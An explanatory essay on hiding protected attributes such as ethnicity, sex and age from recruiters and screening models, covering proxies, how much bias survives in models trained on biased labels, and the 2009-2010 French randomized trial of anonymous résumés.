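# Hiding protected attributes from recruiters and from learned models: what anonymized application trials show

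## What is hidden, from whom, and what a proxy is

In anonymized recruitment, an employer removes names and other identifying details from job applications before anyone decides whom to interview. The aim is to prevent discrimination, because a recruiter who does not know an applicant's ethnic origin or sex should be unable to hold it against them. Employers and governments have tried this in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Australia and Canada, with mixed results. In a French randomized trial, minority candidates fared worse when their applications were anonymized. People who build machine-learning models to rank applicants or score borrowers often do something similar, deleting the column for race or sex before they train the model. In both cases, the remaining information tends to contain clues to what was removed.

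### One application with the top cut off

In an invented example, an application for a bookkeeping job in France begins with a photograph, the name Samira Haddad, a street address and a date of birth in 1974. It then lists a secondary-school diploma from Casablanca dated 1992, an accounting certificate, jobs at three firms since 1995, Arabic as a native language, fluent French and English, and time as treasurer of a women's football club. Someone in the personnel department blacks out the name, photograph, address and date of birth, and passes the rest to the recruiter.

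The recruiter can still work out most of the removed information, except the applicant's face and neighbourhood. A person who finished school in 1992 is probably in their early fifties. The school and the first language suggest a Moroccan background, and the football club suggests that the applicant is a woman. None of this is certain, since many men keep the accounts for women's teams, but a recruiter can form an impression without being certain.

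Ethnic origin, sex and age are protected attributes, which are characteristics on which the law or a policy forbids discrimination. The list varies by law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute on job discrimination, forbids refusing to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 2008). Other laws cover age and disability. A proxy is permitted information that is statistically related to a protected attribute. Postcodes are the standard example, and the diploma date and native language are proxies here.

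An anonymized application is one from which the employer has removed the name and other identifying details before deciding whom to interview. The definition doesn't require removing proxies as well, and an employer who removed every line that correlates with age, sex or origin would have very little left to read. Haddad's thirty years of bookkeeping are the best evidence that she can keep books, but they also indicate her age. Her Arabic suggests her origin, but it might also matter to a firm with clients in Rabat.

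Some of the lines that survive anonymization are ones researchers use to signal a group to employers. *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* (Lippens, Baert and Neyt, 2025) describes fictitious applications that signal age through a birth date or work experience, and sexual orientation through membership of a supportive organization. Applicants who signal a gay, lesbian or bisexual orientation get 30% fewer positive responses on average, so a line about a club may be enough to lose someone an interview. But employers may be reacting to the activism rather than the orientation, and in an earlier meta-analysis, *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021), the penalty was no longer statistically significant once outlying studies were removed.

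### Unawareness, disparate treatment and disparate impact

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a decision is fair if the protected attribute is not among its inputs. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fairness methods for incomplete data, distinguishes leaving the attribute out on purpose from cases where it is missing because people declined to give it or because a regulation restricts its collection. The rule is easy to audit, since an inspector only has to read the list of inputs, but it places no limit on proxies.

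American law distinguishes two complaints an applicant might bring. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. Hiding the attribute directly addresses disparate treatment but does not fully prevent it, because a recruiter can still infer Haddad's Moroccan origin from the Casablanca diploma and reject her for it.

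Hiding a protected attribute may do nothing to prevent disparate impact. The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), a case that Black employees brought over a power company's diploma and test requirements. The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. Nobody at Duke Power had to know an employee's race to apply the diploma rule, so blacking out names would not have changed its effects.

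Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts, but its federal enforcement is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. The opinion doesn't amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims survive it, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The commission's proposal to withdraw the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. If federal enforcement narrows to disparate treatment, employers will presumably find unawareness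 more attractive, because it addresses the claims the government would still pursue.

### Why a recruiter might care about the name

Economists separate two motives for discrimination, and they give different predictions about what hiding a name will do.

Taste-based discrimination is unequal treatment that comes from dislike of a group or preference for one's own. *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) summarizes Gary Becker's model from the 1950s, in which prejudice inflates the cost an employer perceives in hiring from the disliked group. An office manager might expect Haddad to keep excellent books and still prefer not to share an office with a Moroccan colleague. Hiding her name and the other clues to her origin keeps the manager from acting on that dislike when screening applications, so more minority applicants should reach an interview. But the manager will still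 have the same dislike when they meet Haddad in person, so hiding her name may only move the rejection to a later stage.

Statistical discrimination is unequal treatment that comes from using group membership to guess at something unobserved, such as productivity. Here the manager has no feelings about Moroccans but believes that applicants from abroad tend to write poor French, and can't check Haddad's French from the form. The belief may be accurate on average, wrong, or decades out of date. If the name is hidden, the manager still wants to know about her French, so the manager turns to the remaining lines and may give "Arabic, native" more weight than before. If the original belief was wrong, hiding the name could help Haddad a lot, provided the proxies don't lead the manager to apply the same belief. If the manager had been using the name in her favour, for instance by judging a slow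 start to her career more generously in someone who had migrated, hiding it hurts her.

Lippens, Baert and Neyt report that research on the mechanisms of discrimination has not settled which motive dominates in practice. Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) looked for indirect evidence in *Different Market, Same Treatment?* by pooling 2,928 estimates from experiments in hiring and rental housing. The ethnic gap in positive responses was about 15% larger in hiring than in renting, while discrimination by social origin was about 43% greater in renting. They suggest that taste matters more in hiring, because a new employee deals with co-workers and customers every day, and that landlords use social background to guess who will pay the rent. That is a sensible reading, but the experiments measured response rates, not motives, and correcting for publication bias cut the 15% difference to about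 7%. An employer who finds an ethnic gap in its own invitations therefore can't tell from the gap alone how anonymizing will affect it.

### How researchers measure the gap

The older way to look for discrimination was to compare the wages of two groups, adjust for education and experience, and attribute the remaining gap to discrimination. That gap also reflects everything the researcher failed to measure, such as motivation or a good professional network. Researchers then tried sending pairs of actors to interview for the same job, but two actors never behave identically. After an influential 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, the field settled on sending employers fictitious résumés.

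In a correspondence test, researchers send fictitious applications to real vacancies. They match the applications on qualifications and assign the names at random, so that in the standard ethnic version only the name differs systematically. Then they count replies. The usual outcome is the interview rate, the share of applicants whom employers invite to an interview, which many studies call the callback rate. Some studies count any positive reply, such as a request for more information. Lippens and colleagues summarize each experiment by a ratio,

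$$R = \frac{a/n_{\text{minority}}}{c/n_{\text{majority}}}$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the positive replies to each group and the $n$'s are the applications sent. If 1,000 applications under majority names bring 200 replies and 1,000 under minority names bring 142, the ratio is 0.71, or 29% fewer replies for the minority.

The 29% figure is Lippens, Baert and Neyt's pooled estimate for race, ethnicity and national origin, and it is the basic case for anonymizing applications. The gap varies widely by group. Applicants with Middle Eastern or North African names receive 41% fewer positive replies, Northern and Western Europeans applying outside their own group about 19% fewer, and Hispanic applicants, studied mostly in American experiments, hardly any fewer. The overall gap was 34% in the 2021 meta-analysis of 143 experiments.

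The true average may be somewhat smaller, because small studies with striking results are more likely to be published. When Lippens corrected for this in a dataset covering some 1.4 million fictitious applications, many of the estimates for different groups shrank and a few changed sign. For Asian applicants, after a further adjustment for study design, the penalty fell to about 7%, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The gap also varies with the economy, at least in Western Europe, where each percentage point by which unemployment exceeds the level that balances jobseekers and vacancies is associated with a ratio about 7% lower for ethnic minorities. Lippens found no such pattern in North America. A trial of anonymous applications run in a tight labour market may therefore have little discrimination to remove.

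A more basic limitation is that a correspondence test makes applications equivalent except for the name, while real applicants also differ in schooling, experience and first language. These differences often correlate with the protected attribute, and a recruiter may interpret them differently depending on the name. The test gives good evidence that names affect replies, but an employer can't use it to predict who will get interviews once names are removed from real applications.

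### How a screening model learns

A screening model is a program that learns from examples how to score applications. Each example pairs a past application, converted into features such as years of experience or languages spoken, with a label. The label might be a past decision, such as whether a recruiter invited the applicant, or an outcome, such as whether the applicant got good reviews once hired. Training adjusts the model until its scores predict the labels as well as the features allow.

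Removing names from the features does not remove their influence on the labels. Suppose a firm has records of 10,000 equally qualified applicants, and its recruiters invited 20% of the 9,000 majority applicants and 14% of the 1,000 minority applicants. Only minority applicants listed Arabic, and 800 of them did. A model trained on these records with languages but without names will learn to predict a 14% chance of an invitation for applicants who list Arabic and 19.9% for everyone else. Its average score is then about 15.2% for minority applicants and 19.9% for majority applicants, so nearly four-fifths of the recruiters' six-point gap remains. If the firm ranks these applicants by score and interviews from the top, all the Arabic speakers rank below everyone else and may get no interviews, even though the biased recruiters invited some of them.

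Training on outcomes avoids copying the recruiters' decisions directly, but the firm only has reviews for people it hired, and a prejudiced supervisor can write biased reviews. There can also be real differences in outcomes between groups, for example in time spent in the job, and the model will then predict these differences from proxies even if the data contain no prejudice.

### Three questions

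People who argue about blind hiring and blind models often treat three questions as one: whether a reader can recover the hidden attribute from what remains, whether decisions depend on the attribute, and whether outcomes are fairer once it is hidden.

We can infer little about the other questions from a yes to one of them. A recruiter may guess Haddad's origin correctly and then rank everyone on a bookkeeping test alone, in which case the attribute is recoverable but doesn't affect the decision. Another employer may interview 10% of both groups because its recruiters make allowances for minority applicants with less local experience. If anonymizing applications ends those allowances, decisions no longer depend on the attribute, but the interview rates become 11% for majority applicants and 7% for minority applicants.

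The two questions also require different evidence. To study recovery, a researcher trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the remaining information and measures how often it succeeds. To study dependence, the researcher changes the attribute and holds the rest fixed, as a correspondence test does with recruiters. The equivalent for models is counterfactual fairness, which Wang and colleagues define as the requirement that a prediction stay the same when the person's protected attribute is altered. One measure is the share of people whose prediction would flip. But a model that never receives the name will pass a simple name swap, however heavily it relies on Arabic. Deciding when reliance on a proxy counts as dependence on the attribute requires a more formal account of proxies.

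Judging whether outcomes are fairer requires comparing groups and deciding what "fairer" means. Demographic parity means equal rates of positive decisions, here equal interview rates. Equality of opportunity means that *qualified* people in each group have the same chance, so overall rates can differ if the groups differ in qualifications. Calculating either one requires the protected attribute of every applicant. This is an obstacle in American consumer lending, where, according to Wang and colleagues, creditors have to ensure fairness without collecting or using an applicant's race, religion or sex. An employer can keep the attribute in a separate file that recruiters never see. Without such a record, it can't directly check whether hiding the names helped.

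## What theory predicts when an attribute is removed

An employer can calculate some of the consequences of hiding an attribute before running a trial. If a firm trains a model on decisions biased against one group, the model still learns much of the bias through proxies even without the attribute, as the example of the Arabic speakers showed. A short formula gives the share of the bias that remains. Hiding the attribute can also do harm if a reader needs it to interpret the rest of the application. Whether the group gains or loses depends a good deal on how the firm treated it before.

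### How much of a penalty survives

Let $A$ equal 1 for minority applicants and 0 for majority applicants, and let $X$ stand for everything else on the application. Past recruiters gave each applicant a fair score $g(X)$ and then took $d$ points off if the applicant belonged to the minority, so the recorded score is

$$Y = g(X) - dA.$$

The firm now trains a model to predict $Y$ from $X$ alone. If training minimizes the average squared error, the best prediction for an applicant is the average score of everyone with the same $X$. This is a textbook result, and Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, start from it too. Here the average is

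$$E[Y \mid X] = g(X) - d\,p(X),$$

where $p(X)$ is the probability that an applicant with that $X$ belongs to the minority. The model never receives $A$, but it deducts the penalty in proportion to how likely $A = 1$ is. An applicant whose form leaves no doubt loses all $d$ points. Nobody has to program the guess, since it comes out of fitting the old scores.

The group gap that the penalty causes is now $d$ times the difference between the average $p(X)$ of minority applicants and that of majority applicants. Write $\pi$ for the minority's share of all applicants. Among people with the same $X$, a share $p(X)$ belong to the minority, so the average of $p$ is $E[p^2]/\pi$ in the minority and $(\pi - E[p^2])/(1-\pi)$ in the majority. Subtracting gives

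$$\text{gap} = d\,\frac{E[p^2]-\pi^2}{\pi(1-\pi)} = d\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}.$$

The ratio is 0 when $X$ carries no information about the group and 1 when $X$ reveals it completely. It is never above 1, so the penalty can't harm the group's relative position more after the change than before.

For example, 200 of 1,000 applicants might belong to the minority, with 80% of the minority and 10% of the majority living in one postcode area. That area then has 160 minority and 80 majority applicants, so $p$ is two-thirds there. Outside it, 40 of 760 applicants belong to the minority, so $p$ is about 5%. If the old penalty was 10 points, the new model deducts 6.7 points from everyone inside the area and 0.5 from everyone outside. Minority applicants lose 5.4 points on average and majority applicants lose 1.1, which leaves a gap of 4.3 points, or about 43% of the old penalty.

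The total deduction is still 2,000 points. But 80 majority applicants now lose 6.7 points each because of a prejudice against other people, and the 40 minority applicants who live elsewhere mostly escape the deduction.

Adding a second proxy preserves more of the penalty. Suppose 70% of the minority and 5% of the majority list a particular native language, and that language and postcode are unrelated within each group. With both in the model, 62% of the penalty remains. The same formula gives 78% for the Arabic speakers in the earlier example of a screening model, which is the "nearly four-fifths" of the recruiters' gap that remained there.

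The formula assumes a constant penalty, plenty of data and a model flexible enough to learn $p(X)$. A linear model can only approximate $p(X)$, so it usually passes on less of the penalty. If $g$ is linear as well, the surviving share is the $R^2$ from a linear regression of $A$ on $X$. Human recruiters don't minimize squared error, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

It also covers only the penalty, so if the groups differ in $g(X)$, for instance because minority applicants went to worse schools, that gap stays in full. Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann (2012), in *Anonymous job applications in Europe*, likewise note that a hidden characteristic can still predict invitations, either because recruiters deduce it or because it is correlated with education or experience.

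### An experiment with biased labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this thought experiment in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*. They used seven public datasets, on subjects from income to chest X-rays, and studied two protected attributes in one of them, for eight cases in total. In the training data, they changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for members of the disadvantaged group. They then trained models without the protected attribute and tested them on data with the original labels. Their main measure was the gap between the groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with a favourable true label whom the model classifies favourably.

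A second classifier was trained to predict the protected attribute from the other features, to measure how strong the proxies were. It was scored by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

When Ceccon and colleagues flipped every favourable label in the disadvantaged group, the gap grew by 0.27 to 0.47 in the four cases with an AUC above 0.93, and by 0.18 and 0.19 in the two middle cases. It barely changed in the two cases with an AUC below 0.7. This roughly matches the formula's prediction, although the datasets differ in many ways besides their proxies. Better evidence comes from runs within a single dataset, where they removed the features most correlated with the attribute, one at a time, and the same flipped labels did less and less damage.

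Where proxies were weak, the flipped labels also lowered the true positive rate of the *advantaged* group, which is consistent with the theory. A model that can't distinguish the penalized group spreads the penalty over everyone, much as majority applicants lose 6.7 points for living in certain postcodes.

Flipping every label is drastic, because in the income data it leaves the model with no training examples of women recorded as high earners. But flipping only a fifth of the labels widened the gap between men and women in that data from 0.08 to 0.21.

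### Redundant encoding

At the extreme, $p(X)$ is close to 0 or 1 for nearly everyone, and nearly the whole penalty remains. Computer scientists say such data contain a redundant encoding of the attribute, meaning that a model can predict it from other features. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss fairness through unawareness in one sentence for this reason.

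The argument was already familiar by then. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, list redundant encoding in a "catalog of evils" and call it a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", their name for unawareness. The attacker replaces an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. The best-known form is redlining, the refusal of financial services to neighbourhoods whose residents are poor or people of color.

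They expected the problem to be worse online, where a company may hold months or years of a person's activity. They argued that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, citing an informal 2009 study that predicted men's orientation from that of their male friends. They also pointed out that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about it. In the recruiter's case, too, a firm can check its forms for suspicious lines and still miss a combination of lines that are harmless on their own.

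A model may use a proxy even if the past scores contain no prejudice. Hardt and colleagues describe an insurer that knows each applicant's driving record and the language the applicant speaks at home. Language does not help predict claims once the applicant's group is known, but the groups differ in their average claims. The most accurate score therefore uses language as a stand-in for the group, so a careful driver gets a worse score for belonging to a group with more claims.

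They contrast this with a lender that scores people on wealth alone, where wealth determines the chance of repayment and is also correlated with race. Most people would judge the insurer's use of language more harshly than the lender's use of wealth. But Hardt and colleagues construct versions of the two cases in which the score, the outcome and the group have the same joint distribution. An auditor who has only those three columns can't tell the cases apart, and adding the features helps little unless the auditor also knows what they mean and what causes what.

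It is hard to say whether a decision "depends on" the hidden attribute because a model trained without $A$ produces only the sum of the formula's two terms: $g(X)$, the legitimate part of the score, and $d\,p(X)$, the part that stands in for the group. A firm that has $A$ in its training data can try to estimate $d$ and remove the second term, but only by assuming which features are legitimate. Generali Lince and colleagues cite a proof that when $A$ is unavailable at prediction time, the most accurate predictor with equal score distributions across groups has to infer $A$ implicitly.

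Hiding race from a lender may reduce its profit very little. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to model a lender that makes money on a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them don't default. Without constraints, the lender earns the most by setting a separate cutoff for each race. If it is race-blind, it has to use one cutoff for everybody, but it still earns 99.3% of the maximum profit. Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify under that single cutoff than white or Asian people. This lender sees only the score, but if it had other data that encoded race, it could reproduce the separate cutoffs without asking anyone's race.

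### Lost context

In the cases discussed so far, hiding the attribute helps little but does no harm. It becomes harmful when the attribute helps explain something else on the form.

Suppose that, among the same 1,000 applicants, 10% of the majority and 40% of the minority have a career gap. A gap predicts performance 20 points lower for a majority applicant but only 5 points lower for a minority applicant, perhaps because many minority applicants' gaps come from migrating and having to get a diploma recognized. The groups are otherwise equal, and their average performance is also equal, since 10% of 20 and 40% of 5 are both 2 points.

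There are 80 people with a gap in each group. A rule fitted without group membership deducts the average of 20 and 5, which is 12.5 points, from all 160. It underrates each minority applicant with a gap by 7.5 points and overrates each majority applicant with a gap by the same amount. Minority applicants now score 3.75 points lower on average than majority applicants, although the two groups perform equally well and nobody is prejudiced.

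The effect on interviews can be larger than these averages suggest. If everyone without a gap scores 70 and the firm interviews anyone who scores at least 60, it interviews all the minority applicants and 90% of the majority when it knows each applicant's group. Once it hides the group, everyone with a gap scores 57.5. No applicant gains an interview, and the minority's interview rate drops to 60% while the majority's stays at 90%.

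Small minorities are most at risk from this, because the pooled penalty mostly reflects the majority. If the minority made up 5% of applicants instead of 20%, the blind rule would deduct 17.4 points for a gap, close to the 20 that is right for the majority.

Proxies reduce the error here. If the model can combine the career gap with the postcode, it learns to deduct 6.7 points for a gap inside the minority's area and 17.3 outside it, and the average error for minority applicants with a gap falls from 7.5 points to 3.8. So a firm that removes the postcode to get rid of an old penalty also removes the context the model was getting from it. I don't see a general way to avoid this without using the attribute itself.

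Dwork and colleagues give an early version of the argument. In their example, the most talented students in one group go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in another group the reverse is true. An organization that knows only the second group's culture looks for talent by selecting people who studied economics. It may well select equal shares of both groups, so comparing selection rates would not reveal a problem, but it would select the less talented people from the first group.

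The same worry appears in research on recruitment. IZA's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review from a German labour-economics institute, notes that a recruiter who doesn't know that an applicant migrated or comes from a disadvantaged neighbourhood can't use this to explain poor grades, a lack of experience or weak language skills. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, offer this as part of their explanation for the French result.

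The effect occurs only if the recruiter was using the context correctly before. If a recruiter instead uses a career gap as an excuse to reject minority applicants but overlooks it in everyone else, hiding the group would help. We can't tell from theory which kind of recruiter is more common.

### The starting point matters

Krause and colleagues describe three possible outcomes if anonymous applications end all differences in treatment. Where employers were discriminating against the minority, its interview rate rises to match the majority's. Where employers treated both groups equally, nothing changes. Where they were favouring the minority, for example through affirmative action, its interview rate falls.

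Proxies and lost context complicate these predictions. The table below combines the earlier examples. Past scorers interpreted career gaps correctly for each group, then added or subtracted a fixed number of points for minority applicants. The firm trains a new model on their scores, giving it each applicant's postcode and career gap but not their group.

| Past treatment of minority applicants | Minority's average score before | Minority's average score after |
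|---|---|---|
| 10-point penalty | 10 points behind | 6.6 points behind |
| 2-point penalty | 2 points behind | 2.8 points behind |
| No penalty or bonus | Level | 1.9 points behind |
| 5-point bonus | 5 points ahead | 0.5 points ahead |

About 47% of any penalty or bonus remains after the attribute is hidden, slightly more than in the previous calculation, because the career gap is itself a proxy for the group. The loss of context puts the minority another 1.9 points behind, whatever the original penalty or bonus. With these numbers, hiding the attribute helps the minority only if the original penalty was more than about 3.6 points. If a firm was already treating everyone accurately, hiding the attribute leaves the minority worse off, whereas the simpler account predicts no change.

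The figure of 3.6 comes from invented numbers, but some threshold will exist wherever context matters. IZA similarly concludes from the trials that anonymous applications can reduce discrimination only when there is a lot of it, and advises checking the starting point before introducing them. It expects that starting point to be discrimination in most cases, because so many correspondence tests have found it. That expectation is reasonable for a labour market as a whole. It is a much weaker guide to a particular employer, and one keen enough on fairness to consider anonymous applications may not be typical.

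### The case for unawareness as a procedure

Judged as a way to equalize outcomes, unawareness does poorly. It is easier to defend as a rule about how to make decisions.

Removing an attribute guarantees that two applications that differ only in the hidden details reach the recruiter as identical documents, so the recruiter has no basis for treating them differently. The 29% shortfall in replies found in the correspondence tests could not arise at this stage. This guarantee is narrower than what most people want from fairness, but it covers the kind of discrimination for which the experimental evidence is best.

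Removing the attribute also blocks its deliberate use. The first item in the catalogue by Dwork and colleagues is blatant explicit discrimination, where someone checks for group membership and treats members worse. A manager who wants to do this with anonymized applications has to rely on proxies, which are imprecise. Rejecting everyone from the postcode in the example would turn away 80 majority applicants and still let 40 minority applicants through. A determined manager with better proxies could do more harm, but many people who would act on a name might not go to the trouble of using proxies.

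Unawareness is easy to audit even at a firm that hires five people a year, where a comparison of interview rates would mean little. The main alternatives require more. Dwork and colleagues propose treating similar people similarly, which requires an agreed measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand. They admit that justifying such a measure is among the most challenging parts of their proposal. Hardt and colleagues' standard, equality of opportunity, requires data on each person's group and a reliable record of who turned out to be qualified, and many employers have neither.

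The simplicity has a cost, because a firm may point to the blacked-out names as a reason not to check whether its outcomes improved.

A visible rule can also affect who applies. IZA suggests that employers can use anonymous applications to commit credibly to judging skills and qualifications alone. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2025) reports a large online experiment with a simulated labour market. Candidates for a technical coding task were asked how willing they were to apply with a résumé that showed their gender and age, and with one that hid them. Hiding these details made candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job more likely to apply. The calculations above hold the applicant pool fixed, so they leave out this benefit.

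## The French randomized trial

The first large randomized trial of anonymized applications ran in eight French departments between November 2009 and November 2010. It grew out of an equal-opportunity act, passed in March 2006, that required firms with more than fifty employees to recruit from anonymized résumés. Riots in the suburbs of Paris and other cities in November 2005 had drawn attention to unequal chances at school and at work. The government never issued the regulations needed to enforce the act, according to *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, a policy history from J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomized trials. In 2009 the public employment service, Pôle emploi, began offering anonymized résumés to willing firms, and the economists Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon used the trial to study the effects.

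The researchers delivered a final report in March 2011 and published the academic article in 2015. The two versions agree on the main result but differ somewhat on its cause.

The trial tested what happens when a firm that has agreed to be observed receives anonymized résumés instead of ordinary ones. It was not meant to measure how much French employers discriminate. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2011), in *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme*, point out that a study that needs the firm's consent would measure this poorly, since only the "good pupils" would agree to take part. Correspondence tests measure it better because employers don't know they are being tested.

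### How the trial worked

A vacancy was eligible if it came from a firm with more than fifty employees and was for a job that lasted more than three months and was not an internship, an apprenticeship or a subsidized non-market job. The employer also had to want Pôle emploi to preselect candidates from their résumés, which the service does for free.

Some 6,000 vacancies met these conditions, and 1,005 entered the trial. Employers' refusals explain only part of the difference. According to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, 62% of the firms that were offered the trial accepted, which implies that the employment service offered it for only about 1,600 vacancies. In the early months, its advisers proposed the trial to fewer than half of the eligible employers because they found it hard to explain and feared extra work and dissatisfied recruiters. The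 sample therefore depended both on which employers accepted and on which ones the advisers approached, and advisers could skip employers with whom they expected an awkward conversation.

Once an employer agreed, the adviser advertised the job, picked suitable candidates and registered a first batch of résumés. A computer program then randomly assigned the whole batch, with equal probability, to go out with or without names. If advisers had known beforehand that a vacancy would be anonymous, they might have chosen different candidates for it, such as more from immigrant families, and the two sets of vacancies would no longer have been comparable. Because the program randomized by vacancy, recruiters never had to compare an anonymized résumé from Pôle emploi with a named one from the same batch.

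For anonymous vacancies, the service removed the applicant's name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children, but kept the work history, diplomas and languages. If the recruiter wanted to meet someone, the adviser arranged the appointment, so the recruiter learned who the candidate was only at the interview. Applicants had no say in this, though posters in the agencies and a notice on the website told them that their résumés might be anonymized.

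The trial started badly. Advisers normally forward résumés as they come in, but the trial required them to collect a batch first, and candidates had to retype their résumés into an online form, which many found difficult. Between November and the end of March, only about five vacancies a week entered the trial, against a target of 1,000 in total. Some advisers, under pressure to send an employer something, drew lots after finding very few candidates. Others drew lots before choosing the candidates, which the design was supposed to prevent. The researchers excluded 15 vacancies for breaches like these in the first five months.

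From 22 February 2010, a simpler procedure let candidates submit whatever résumé they already had. Staff at Pôle emploi's headquarters recorded its contents, drew the lots, and blacked out identifying details on the résumés to be anonymized. About four in five vacancies in the trial used this procedure, which also took the draw away from advisers, who had an interest in finishing it quickly.

The anonymity was also partial because employers could still receive named applications for the same job from other sources, such as newspaper advertisements, internal candidates and unsolicited applicants. These sources supplied two out of three hires in the sample. The trial thus shows the effect of anonymizing only some résumés, whereas the 2006 act would have removed the names from all of them.

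### What happened to minority candidates

The results cover 1,268 applicants for 598 vacancies. The researchers followed the applicants through administrative records and telephone surveys. They classed candidates as minority if they were born abroad, had immigrant parents, or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. Residents of deprived neighbourhoods counted even if they had traditional French names, so the main result is not purely about ethnic origin.

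Minority candidates' interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates when résumés carried names, and about 13 points below when they didn't. The interview gap widened by 10.7 points and the hiring gap by 3.7 points. J-PAL gives these figures for the published study. The 2011 report expressed the results as rounded odds, which imply a slightly smaller change but show where it came from.

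| Outcome | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Minority candidates interviewed | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Other candidates interviewed | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |
| Women interviewed, male recruiter | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6 |
| Men interviewed, male recruiter | 1 in 5 | 1 in 13 |
| Women hired, male recruiter | 1 in 167 | 1 in 17 |
| Men hired, male recruiter | 1 in 34 | 1 in 59 |

Minority candidates lost more than half of their interviews. The total number of interviews per vacancy didn't change, so those interviews went to other candidates.

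Recruiters who could see neither a name nor an address still interviewed other candidates at more than three and a half times the rate of minority candidates. Something in the rest of the résumé must have produced this gap, whether it was weaker qualifications, interrupted careers or proxies for origin. Because of the random draw, the named batches probably contained much the same differences, yet the gap there was only 2.4 percentage points. Recruiters who saw the names must, on balance, have treated minority candidates somewhat more favorably because of them. A correspondence test of these particular firms, with equal résumés and different names, might well have found a preference for the minority names.

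So although the gap was small when recruiters saw names and large when they didn't, this doesn't mean that these firms treated equal applicants almost equally when they saw names, or that hiding names made recruiters more prejudiced.

### Men, women and age

The trial also found clear favouritism of the kind that anonymous applications are meant to stop. When recruiters could see who was applying, they tended to choose candidates of their own sex, and young recruiters tended to choose young candidates. Economists call this preference for people like oneself homophily. When names were hidden, male recruiters interviewed more women and young recruiters interviewed more older candidates.

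When names were hidden, about one in three of the women whom male recruiters interviewed got the job, compared with one in six when names were shown. If anonymous applications only postponed rejection until the interview, as an old objection holds, that share should have fallen. Behaghel and colleagues conclude that anonymity can do more than delay discrimination until a later stage of hiring.

However, the hiring numbers are based on very few people. About half of the 1,268 applicants had their names on their résumés. If recruiters and applicants were each evenly split by sex, only about 160 of those applicants were women with a male recruiter, so a hiring rate of 1 in 167 means that one woman was hired.

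When male recruiters couldn't see applicants' sex, the interview gap went from 16 points in men's favour to 9 points in women's. This is odd, because removing a preference for men should leave only the gap justified by the rest of the résumés. Perhaps the women had better résumés, but the 2011 report describes the same pattern, in weaker form, for female recruiters. If the gap reversed there too, blinded recruiters of each sex chose more applicants of the other sex, which they could hardly have done on purpose. Chance probably explains part of the swing, and differences between the jobs for which men and women recruit may explain some of it too. It seems safer to conclude that the preference for one's own sex disappeared than to take the reversal literally.

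Averaged over all recruiters, anonymity did not improve the chances of women or older candidates, because the preferences of recruiters of both sexes and various ages roughly cancelled out. However, women gained in vacancies where they competed with men. A woman who applies to a firm with a male recruiter may care little that a female recruiter elsewhere would have favoured her, so the average does not reflect a real change in who gets which job.

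### What the résumés still gave away

The researchers also examined leakage from the anonymized résumés, the degree to which a removed attribute can still be predicted from what remains. A foreign-language skill, Arabic in particular, was a sign of immigrant origin, and a recruiter could estimate the applicant's age from dates on the résumé.

If recruiters had used the language clue, anonymity should have mattered less for applicants who listed such a language, because their origin was never fully hidden. At a firm that gave minority candidates credit, these applicants should have kept some of it. The researchers found instead that anonymity had about the same effect on applicants with these skills as on those without.

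One interpretation is that recruiters skim, so they immediately notice what a name at the top of the page suggests about origin but read a line about Arabic near the bottom as just a language skill. The results on age also suggest this, since young recruiters' preference for young candidates weakened even though they could still have worked out who was older from the dates.

The other interpretation is that the trial was too small to detect a difference. Only some of the minority applicants listed a language that hinted at their background, and comparing the effect of anonymity between two subgroups takes far more data than estimating it for everyone. The finding is decent evidence that recruiters generally didn't infer minority status from the anonymized résumés, but it doesn't rule out that a few did.

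### Willing firms

Two explanations for the main result remain. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) attributes it to firms choosing whether to join the programme and to recruiters losing the context for negative signals.

Self-selection distorts a trial when those who volunteer differ from those who do not. Firms that declined to take part kept receiving ordinary résumés, as did the volunteers in the control group, so the researchers could compare how the two groups treated minority candidates when names were visible. The firms were similar on most observable characteristics, but J-PAL reports that the volunteers were twice as likely to interview minority candidates.

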